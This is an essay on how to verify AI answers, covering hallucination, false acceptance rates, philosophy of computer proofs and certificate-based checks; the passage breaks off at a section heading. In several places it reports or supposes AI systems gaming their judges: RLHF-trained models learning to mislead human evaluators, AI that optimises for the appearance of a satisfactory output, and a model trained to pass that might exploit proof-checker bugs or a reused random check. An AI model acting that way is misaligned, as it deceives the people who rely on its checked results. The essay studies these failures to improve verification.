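# Verified and merely convincing AI answers: what it takes to know that a machine's answer is correct

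## What separates a correct answer, a convincing one and a verified one

People now ask large language models about nearly everything, from tax rules to open problems in mathematics. The replies are well written whether they are right or wrong, and the person asking often can't tell which, since people rarely ask questions they can already answer. To check an answer, that person can read it closely, ask an expert, run a test, give the answer to a second model, or demand a proof that a machine can check line by line. These methods differ greatly in how strongly they justify calling the answer correct.

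Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that in November 2025 they asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". DeepSeek's reply opened with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are wrong, and none of the replies was "I don't know". Each is grammatical, specific and confident, but a correct answer would be too, so these qualities can't be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

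Comparing initials is a crude test, but it does slightly better. It rules out Claude's answer, because the initials of the fund Claude named don't spell PGGB. The other two answers pass the test and are still wrong. *Automation and Validation*, a short essay on checking AI output, classes such tests as consistency checks, which are easy to run and which a correct answer must pass, but passing them doesn't show that an answer is correct.

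An answer is *correct* when it meets the question's requirements, whatever anyone thinks of it. It is *convincing* when its judges tend to accept it, whether or not it is correct. A *judge* is any person or program that accepts or rejects answers, such as a human reader, another model, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. A judge's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. An answer is *verified* when it has passed a check with a very low false acceptance rate. Passing the initials test does not verify an answer, because the test accepted two wrong answers out of three.

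Correctness depends on what exactly the question demands, and that is easier to lose sight of than one might think. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posed ten questions from their own mathematical research and commented on the AI attempts. Paul Nelson had asked for one function that works for every member of a certain family. Some attempts constructed a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process with a prescribed long-run behaviour, and had barred any process whose rules simply use the formula for that behaviour. The best attempt she saw was a standard recipe that does just that. The mathematics in such attempts may be flawless. They are incorrect answers all the same, because they miss the *specification*, the precise statement of what an answer must satisfy. (The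 PGGB question barely has one, since the same letters can mean different things in different trades.)

An answer can be correct or convincing without being both. OpenAI published an attempt at Nelson's question in February 2026. The proof was wrong, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) records that the company first believed it was likely correct and changed its mind after the official commentary and analysis by outside readers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes the opposite case, a side experiment that rewarded a model strictly for being right. Its answers became correct more often, yet human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and the human evaluators tended to mark them "unsure".

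### Where fluent errors come from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, or fragment of text), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit these probabilities to a huge body of writing. No one has labelled the statements in that writing as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

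Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model that has processed enough text gets them right, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern. OpenAI compares predicting birthdays to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday. No amount of skill at image recognition would help, because the pictures don't contain the information. A model asked for a stranger's birthday can still produce a plausible date.

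Kalai and colleagues turn this into mathematics. They compare two tasks, producing valid text and merely sorting text into valid and invalid, and prove a lower bound that is roughly

error rate when producing text ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting it,

minus correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So where valid and invalid statements look alike, as with birthdays, errors in the output have to follow. In a simplified setting they get a more concrete figure. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals occur over and over, and models rarely miss them. The bound holds even for training text without a single false statement in it. It covers pretraining only, though, and developers do a lot to a model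 afterwards.

Developers often adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate sample answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that the judges accept, which amounts to rewarding truth when the judges recognise true answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which RLHF reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so the method does not inherently produce falsehoods.

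Problems arise when the judges miss errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training shifts a model towards detailed fabrication if ratings favour length and confidence. People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what helps them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), a user study of different styles of AI advice, the style that participants liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, while the style that improved it most ranked in the middle for preference.

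Most automatically scored tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

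### What an acceptance is worth

How likely an answer accepted by a judge is to be correct depends on the share of all judged answers that are correct, the share *a* of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the share *f* of wrong answers that the judge accepts, called the false acceptance rate.

In an invented example, a judge with *a* = 95% and *f* = 40% reviews 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. The judge accepts 665 of the correct answers and 120 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 785 accepted answers, 665 are correct, so an accepted answer is correct with probability of about 85%.

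The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of right to wrong. If a share *p* of all answers is correct, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers in the ratio *pa* to (1 − *p*)*f*. Hence

**odds that an accepted answer is correct = prior odds × *a*/*f***

where the prior odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), here 700 to 300. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The table shows how the result varies with *f*, keeping *a* at 95%.

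| Share of all answers that are correct | *f* = 65% | *f* = 40% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 7% | 11% | 83% |

The probability that an accepted answer is correct depends almost entirely on *f*. If the judge in the first row accepted every correct answer (*a* = 100%) while *f* stayed at 40%, that probability would rise by less than one percentage point. Cutting *f* to 1% instead would remove nearly all the doubt. If *f* equals *a*, as it does for someone who accepts answers for their fluency, acceptance doesn't change the probability at all.

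A harsh judge can be excellent by this measure. Suppose a judge accepts only 10% of correct answers but just one wrong answer in a thousand. Then *a*/*f* is 100, and if 70% of answers are correct at the start, an accepted answer has a 99.6% probability of being correct. A rejection from the same judge barely changes the probability, lowering it from 70% to 68%.

Hard questions do produce low prior odds, as in the bottom row of the table. In the *First Proof* team's own tests, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI proofs from the project's second round, of which mathematicians had judged three correct and 13 flawed. With those prior odds and the judge from the example, an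 accepted proof would have a 35% probability of being correct. If *f* were 1%, the probability would be 96%.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that in the same second round, seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems, counting solutions that needed only minor revisions as passes. That is a good measure of what AI systems could do in May 2026, but someone with a single proof needs to know what share of individual proofs are correct.

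Prior odds also explain why it matters that a model can decline to answer. When o4-mini answered a SimpleQA question, the odds that its answer was correct were 24 to 75. For gpt-5-thinking-mini they were 22 to 26. If the judge has *a* = 95% and *f* = 40%, an answer it accepts is correct with probability 43% for o4-mini and 67% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini had the better accuracy score.

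### When answers are chosen for being accepted

The value of *f* depends on both the judge and the wrong answers the judge sees. Suppose half the wrong answers are crude and half are polished, and the judge accepts 15% of the crude ones and 65% of the polished ones, so *f* is 40% overall. Developers then train the system against this judge until all its wrong answers are polished, while the share of correct answers stays at 70%. The judge hasn't changed, but *f* is now 65%. Total acceptance has risen from 78.5% to 86%, which would look like progress to anyone tracking only approval, but the probability that an accepted answer is correct has fallen from 85% to 77%.

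This can also happen without training, because drawing many answers and keeping one that a fallible judge accepts gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted. Tao sees this as part of a general tendency. In his view, generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output" and therefore tends to exploit any difference between what a test rewards and what it was meant to detect. He ties this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The tendency is real, but its size has to be measured. Selection can also raise the share of correct answers, and then the gain in prior odds may outweigh the loss in *a*/*f*.

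Mathematical proofs show how an error can look convincing. Shmuel Weinberger found that the AI proofs for his *First Proof* question relied on a false lemma. His one-line counterexample shifts the whole number line by some distance, which moves every point, although the lemma implies that one must stay fixed. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines eight AI proofs and traces every failure to an unjustified assumption presented as given. A reader could check nearly every step of such a proof, find no error, and still accept a wrong result. Asking the models to be careful does not solve the problem either. *Nature* reported that in the second round of *First Proof*, they still produced false statements when explicitly told to check their references.

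Using an AI system can make people's own answers more polished. *Diptych* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps music producers compare recordings. After using it, people wrote longer judgments that mentioned stereo width and beats per minute, but experts' agreement with those judgments did not increase correspondingly.

Similar judges tend to share blind spots, so their errors in checking an answer are often not independent. If they were independent, and each check let through 40% of wrong answers, a wrong answer would pass twelve checks about once in 60,000 times. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft in number theory that went through twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, some of the strongest models of autumn 2026. The reviews found no error, but OSVerify, a checking system from Liu's own circle of collaborators,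 found one. This is a single case, and OSVerify's builders had reason to pick it, but it shows that twelve acceptances need not give much more assurance than one.

Philosophical argument concerns what entitles a person to rely on a check at all. The theory of computation concerns which questions allow a check that takes little computation and has a tiny *f*, and experiments measure how large *f* is for actual people, models and test suites. Machine-checked proof shows how close to zero *f* can get once someone has written a specification. Case reports, audits and surveys show what still goes wrong and how much checking people really do.

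## Philosophical arguments about knowing what a machine has found

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (200d to 201c), the young mathematician Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is simply true belief. Socrates replies with the example of a jury deciding a case of robbery or assault that only an eyewitness could know about. The water clock gives the speakers too little time to teach the jurors what happened, but they are skilled persuaders, and the jury reaches the right verdict. Socrates says that the jurors now have a true belief but still don't know what happened, so knowledge can't just be true belief.

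Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, pointed out in 1980 that this passage contains two complaints. The jurors may lack knowledge because rhetoric persuaded them, and rhetoric would have worked just as well for a false story. Or they may lack it because they weren't at the scene, in which case even an honest and careful witness couldn't have given it to them. If the first complaint is right, a better check of an AI's answer solves the problem. But if second-hand belief is never knowledge, no check by anyone else is enough, and people know only what they have worked through themselves.

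### Sensitivity, safety and reliability

Much of modern epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, develops the complaint about rhetoric. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people know something only if their belief is *sensitive*, meaning that they wouldn't hold it if it were false and they used the same method. The jury's belief fails this test, since a good speaker could have persuaded them of the opposite verdict. Ernest Sosa argued in 1999 that a belief must instead be *safe*, meaning that someone who forms it in the same way could not easily have ended up with a false one. According to Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism* (1979), a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.

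A single AI answer can show how these differ, although they sound alike. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when the last train leaves her town, and it correctly replies 23:40. The chatbot has no access to live timetables, but the time appears in its training data, and the railway hasn't changed it for twenty years.

Her belief isn't sensitive, because if the last train no longer left at 23:40, the most likely reason would be a recent change, and the chatbot would still have answered 23:40. The belief is safe, though, as long as nobody came close to changing the timetable. If the railway's managers had voted last week on moving the train and the proposal had lost by one vote, her belief would not be safe, because she could easily have been wrong. The chatbot's answer and her reasons for trusting it would be the same in both cases.

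A reliabilist would ignore the vote and ask how often the process that produced the answer gets things right. That depends on how the process is described. Asking this chatbot about old timetables may give a correct answer 99 times in 100, while asking it for facts in general may do so far less often. Every answer belongs to many such classes, and reliabilism doesn't specify which one counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and anyone who applies a published accuracy figure to a particular answer faces it too.

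Sensitivity corresponds roughly to the false acceptance rate *f*, because both concern what happens when an answer is wrong. The reliabilist's measure is closer to the share of accepted answers that are correct. So a judge who accepts everything will do very well on the reliabilist's measure if nearly all the answers are right, even though each acceptance is insensitive.

These definitions need a small repair to work for mathematics. Suppose a chatbot says that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime. The claim is true in every possible situation, so any belief in it would be safe, even one based on a coin toss. The usual repair is to also consider similar questions. If the chatbot would also have said that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, a person who believed it about 2⁶¹ − 1 was lucky to be right, because 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Whether someone knows a mathematical claim therefore depends partly on how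 their method handles other claims, including false ones.

### Can a proof that nobody can read give knowledge?

The complaint about second-hand belief returned after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof assumes that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. It lists arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in that map, and shows for each arrangement that a map containing it can't be the smallest. Alfred Kempe had published a proof with four cases in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand cases, too many to work through by hand.

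In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) retell Appel's story about an early talk on the proof of the four-color theorem. Listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned the older group's unease into an argument in 1979. He wrote that traditional proofs are convincing, can in principle be written out in a formal language, and are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through them. Nobody could go through the proof of the four-color theorem in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept the part they can't survey because experience with hardware and programs has led them to trust the machine. He concluded that this was the first theorem people knew *a posteriori* (partly from experience) instead of *a priori*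 (by reasoning alone), and that mathematicians would have to change what they meant by "proof" to count the result as one.

Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that neither a good mathematician's proof nor a computer's becomes a different kind of proof when a reader can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new, since a long calculation by hand also depends on nobody making a mistake. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. But he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which suggests that he shared some of Tymoczko's discomfort.

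In his 1998 reply, Tyler Burge starts with the example of memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof remembers having proved a lemma yesterday and uses it without first testing her memory. Her conclusion rests on the lemma and the reasoning behind it, not on any premise about how good her memory is. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge regards memory in such cases as purely preservative, meaning that it keeps a result available without adding anything to its justification. Burge thought a computer could play a similar part. Appel and Haken's program carried out reasoning that they understood and would have done themselves, given enough time. In his view, they were entitled to rely on it unless they had reason to suspect a malfunction.

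Burge later gave up a closely related view, that another person's word could give a purely a priori warrant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he came to regard this view as a large mistake, because the listener has to perceive the words. A mathematician has to read a computer's output too, so the same concession seems to apply there. *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* also rejects Mark McEvoy's more recent defence of the a priori view.

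Tymoczko may well have been right that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but less follows from this than he thought. Dag Prawitz, whose view Secco and Pereira also describe, agrees that the knowledge is a posteriori, and adds that a computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a human's. Burge's a priori entitlement doesn't guarantee against error, since evidence of a fault would remove the entitlement.

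The condition in Burge's argument that matters most for AI is that people understand what the machine is doing. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply this condition to neural networks. At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which case their program was checking and how, but nobody can give such an account of what a large language model is doing. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned from examples to recognise four-colourable graphs and makes no mistakes in testing. If it gave a positive result for every one of Appel and Haken's cases, that would be strong evidence, like the evidence from a well-tested instrument, but not a priori knowledge.

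They get round this by having the opaque system write out a proof and then running a proof checker that people do understand. The checker has the same role as Appel and Haken's program, and it no longer matters how the proof was found. The checker can confirm that the proof is valid, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the intended claim.

### Belief as a social process

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different argument against machine verification. Some of their colleagues hoped to use machines to prove programs correct, much as mathematicians prove theorems. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem once colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in their own work, which tends to bring mistakes to light.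 The written proof alone does not convince them, because such proofs are informal and often contain mistakes. Machine verifications, they argued, could never go through this process, because they are long and dull, each concerns a single program, and nobody would read them or build on them. Nobody would therefore have good reason to believe them.

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article with proofs in the strict formal sense that David Hilbert defined a century ago. In Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues' *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Efim Zelmanov writes that if a program declared a proof correct but he couldn't see any big ideas in it, he would probably go on thinking about the problem as before.

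But the social process is a weaker check than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis supposed. Bayer and colleagues describe a theorem Noel Baker published in 1970 about repeatedly applying certain functions. Mathematicians read and accepted the proof, cited the theorem in surveys and adapted the method to prove other results, just as the social account requires. After about half a century, the proof turned out to be flawed, and Lasse Rempe and David Sixsmith found that even a very simple function contradicts one of its key steps. Baker's theorem is an open question again, and so are several results that depended on it.

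Sometimes referees can't reach a verdict on a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, the referees spent years on it and couldn't certify it as a whole. Hales turned to a proof checker because human readers had given up, and the formal version took about 20 work-years.

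De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read machine proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. Mathematicians won't discuss a proof that long with each other, but they do build on machine-checked results through a shared library of Lean proofs, and they argue about definitions and statements much as they always have. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said at a 2026 symposium that people remain responsible for checking whether the formal statements capture a paper's intended meaning (*Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, The Stanford Daily, 2026).

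This leaves a gap in the 1979 argument. Once a community has examined the checker, it can rely on that checker for every machine proof instead of examining each proof itself. People still need to read the statement of each new result, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Formalising a proof has also become much faster. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow, while OpenAI took 17 hours. His figure is a guess that depends on another guess, that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. A preprint also disputes that the formal proof matches the paper's argument. But even if Cook's estimate is ten times too high, people would still need more than 13,000 hours.

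Human reading hasn't become easier in the same way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error in one. According to The Indian Express, 300 of the remaining 719 main results have Lean formalisations. People have to check the other 419 by reading them, and Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, objects to handing researchers this unpaid work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis worried about machine-made proofs that no one would read. Their worry now applies best to machine-made proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, because no proof checker has verified them either.

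### When a track record justifies trust

Most AI answers come without a proof, so the user has to decide whether to believe them without one. David Hume thought that people believe testimony because they have learned from experience that it is mostly true. Burge proposed that people are entitled by default to believe what others say. In outline, he reasoned that intelligible speech is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can generally rely on rational sources to present the truth. This reasoning is shaky for a chatbot, whose text is just as intelligible when it contains an invented meaning for PGGB. A user who knows this has a reason not to believe the chatbot by default and to ask for its track record.

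In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism* for computer simulations, which, like many AI systems, involve too many steps for a person to follow. They argued that someone may justifiably believe a simulation's results without following the steps if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

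All of this can also be evidence for a language model, but it is weaker evidence. People who build a simulation usually write down equations for what they are simulating and can say roughly where those equations stop applying. Nobody has such equations for a chatbot's answers about tax law. And when several language models agree, it may only be because they miss the same errors, like the models that reviewed the same number theory draft twelve times without finding its error.

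Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If a system has answered 300 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1%, because a system that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, *n* answers without an error rule out error rates above roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the next question resembles the earlier ones.

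A system's overall record often doesn't show how reliable it is on hard questions. For example, a system that gets 98% of routine questions right and 50% of hard ones would get nearly 96% right overall if 950 of every 1,000 questions were routine. But an expert who answers the routine questions herself and brings the system only the hard ones would find it wrong half the time. A separate record for hard questions would show this, but it is difficult to compile because someone has to find out the right answers first.

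A proof checker's record on easy proofs is much better evidence of how it will do on hard ones, because checking a deep theorem takes the same kinds of small steps as checking an easy one, only more of them. The exception is a proof that exploits a fault in the checker. Sundararajan warns that bugs in the core of Lean could let invalid reasoning through. Mathematicians writing ordinary proofs had little reason to look for such bugs, but a system trained to get its proofs accepted might stumble on one and use it, so years of honest use don't fully show that the checker would reject such a proof.

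### Is a machine-checked result an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes up Socrates' complaint about second-hand belief in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has accepted, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He follows Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt. Friedman concedes that this standard is far too strict for everyday life, but thinks mathematicians can meet it because they deal in abstract objects. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. In his view, Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, and its certificate is a poor substitute for a person who doubts.

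The best reply begins with the fact that mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Even reading a proof doesn't settle whether the theorem is true. Many able people convinced themselves of Baker's theorem. Personal conviction also has a false acceptance rate, which for long proofs may well be higher than a proof checker's.

Relying on a checker also differs from deferring to an expert, because anyone can repeat the check. Appel made a similar point about the four-colour theorem in 1984, saying that a worried reader could program the calculation afresh and that such proofs were easily replicable. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods, proposes that a person check the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system check the long, mechanical part. Someone who has read the formal statement, understood its definitions and rerun the checker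 is relying on much more than an authority's word.

Friedman is right about someone who has read only a company's announcement that Lean accepted a proof. He may also be right that people who rely on a checker don't *know* the result, if knowing requires going through the reasoning oneself. But by that standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use.

### Knowing that a claim is true and understanding why

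Some of Friedman's dissatisfaction is about understanding, which a certificate does not provide. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was still not fully understood, more than twenty years after Appel and Haken had proved it. People knew that four colours suffice but had no satisfying explanation of why.

In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) argued that this gap is about to matter much more. While proofs were scarce, solving an open problem was a good proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics, since it usually took real human expertise. AI systems now produce proofs in abundance, and the proxy no longer works. In his view, optimising for solved problems alone has become "actively harmful" to the field. He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't destinations. Grant Sanderson, who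 makes popular videos about mathematics, argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians should give a compelling new explanation the kind of academic credit that a new proof has had.

At the Stanford meeting that spring, Tao had suggested testing whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. It's a good test because an audience will ask what happens without one of the assumptions, or why the obvious approach fails. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can't answer these questions, however certain the theorem is.

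But feeling that one understands a proof is poor evidence that it is correct. The mathematicians who adapted Baker's method presumably thought they understood why it worked.

Understanding does help with a different part of correctness, which is whether the problem on paper is the one people wanted solved. In a later version of the lecture, covered in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, Tao worried that in power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design, an AI system might find a solution that is perfect within a mathematical model but useless or dangerous outside it, and that people who had never worked through the model might not notice. He offered this as a concern about the near future and gave no measurements. But it took someone who understood Paul Nelson's *First Proof* question to see that some AI attempts had answered an easier one.

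## Theory of computation: when checking an answer is easier than finding it

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk on 2⁶⁷ − 1, the number from the earlier example that is easily mistaken for a prime. As the story goes, he worked out the number on one side of the blackboard, multiplied its two prime factors on the other, got the same result and sat down without a word. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. The audience could check them by following the multiplication, without knowing how he had found them or whether he was usually careful.

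Cole's factors are a *certificate*, which is information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check if the answer is "no". Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does *N* have a factor between 2 and *k*?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP can also be answered in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

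The definition requires certificates only for "yes" answers. Factoring has them for "no" answers too, since a complete list of the prime factors of *N* shows whether any of them is as small as *k*, and fast tests can confirm that each factor is prime. For other questions, a "no" can be much harder to check. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied how far one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. A suitable colouring exists up to 7,824, and a short program can check it almost at once, but their proof that none exists up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

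### One counterexample is enough

The gap is even wider when a claim covers infinitely many cases. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to a point. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how it stretches volume near a point, and the map is reversible near any point where the determinant isn't zero. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in general form in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original one everywhere. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* lists Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among the well-known mathematicians whose claimed proofs contained subtle errors.

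On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Checking it takes two calculations. The first is to differentiate each of the three formulas with respect to *x*, *y* and *z*, arrange the nine results in a 3 × 3 grid and work out its determinant. Every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. The second is to apply the map to the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). It sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, *xy* is −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second gives −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third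 gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding such a formula looks nearly hopeless by comparison. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calculates that for a map of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, which must all vanish, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Yet he calls the verification extremely quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, repeated it within two days of the announcement in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. They also confirmed that the example extends to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

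Nothing comparable is available for two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. According to SciTechDaily, calculations have ruled out counterexamples up to degree 100, but infinitely many degrees remain, so only a general argument could show that no counterexample exists. A formal proof would be a certificate for that claim, but someone would have to find it first.

An answer of "there is none" is also easy to get wrong. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) recounts asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right because nobody had found one, which was presumably true in the text it had learned from. The reply included nothing Cook could check, whereas three lines of algebra were enough to refute it.

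### Asking a random question

Some answers are checkable without any certificate. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large square tables of numbers, or matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C* as the product. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications by the school method, so repeating the calculation would be slow. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut:

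1. Draw a list *r* of 10,000 random zeros and ones.
2. Compute *Br*, and then *A*(*Br*).
3. Compute *Cr*, and reject *C* if the two results differ.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 300 million operations. A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the table of its errors, *D* = *AB* − *C*, has a non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. With the other elements of *r* fixed, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the *i*-th element of *Dr*, so at most one of the two values can make that element zero. *C* passes only if it is zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent rounds lower this bound to 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, and take about 6 billion operations in total.

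The answerer must not know *r* in advance. For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If someone returns 51 instead of 50, the error shows up for two of the four possible lists *r*, (0, 1) and (1, 1). But someone who knows that *r* will be (1, 1) can return (44, 49) as the second row and pass, because the check then depends only on the row's sum, and 44 + 49 and 43 + 50 are both 93. A checker that draws *r* once and reuses it for every answer has the same weakness, because a model trained to pass could end up with errors that cancel for that *r*.

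When the checker can't send *r* after receiving the answer, the answerer can be required to compute *r* by applying a scrambling function to the answer. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes this method, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, as a way to make a check work without back-and-forth. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that controlling the function's output is computationally hard.

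With a fresh *r* each time, the false acceptance rate *f* is at most one in 1,048,576 for *every* wrong matrix. A rate measured on a sample of wrong answers, by contrast, can rise when the wrong answers become more polished. Even with this bound, if a model submits a million wrong matrices and someone keeps the first one accepted, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 61%. Twenty more rounds per matrix reduce that limit to about one in a million.

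Random numbers also speed up the check that Alpöge's determinant is −2 everywhere. If it weren't, adding 2 to it would give a polynomial of degree at most 18 that isn't zero everywhere. When each coordinate of a point is drawn at random from a million whole numbers, such a polynomial has at most an 18 in a million chance of being zero there. So a person could get very good evidence by computing the determinant at a single random point with ordinary arithmetic.

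### Checking one output without trusting the program

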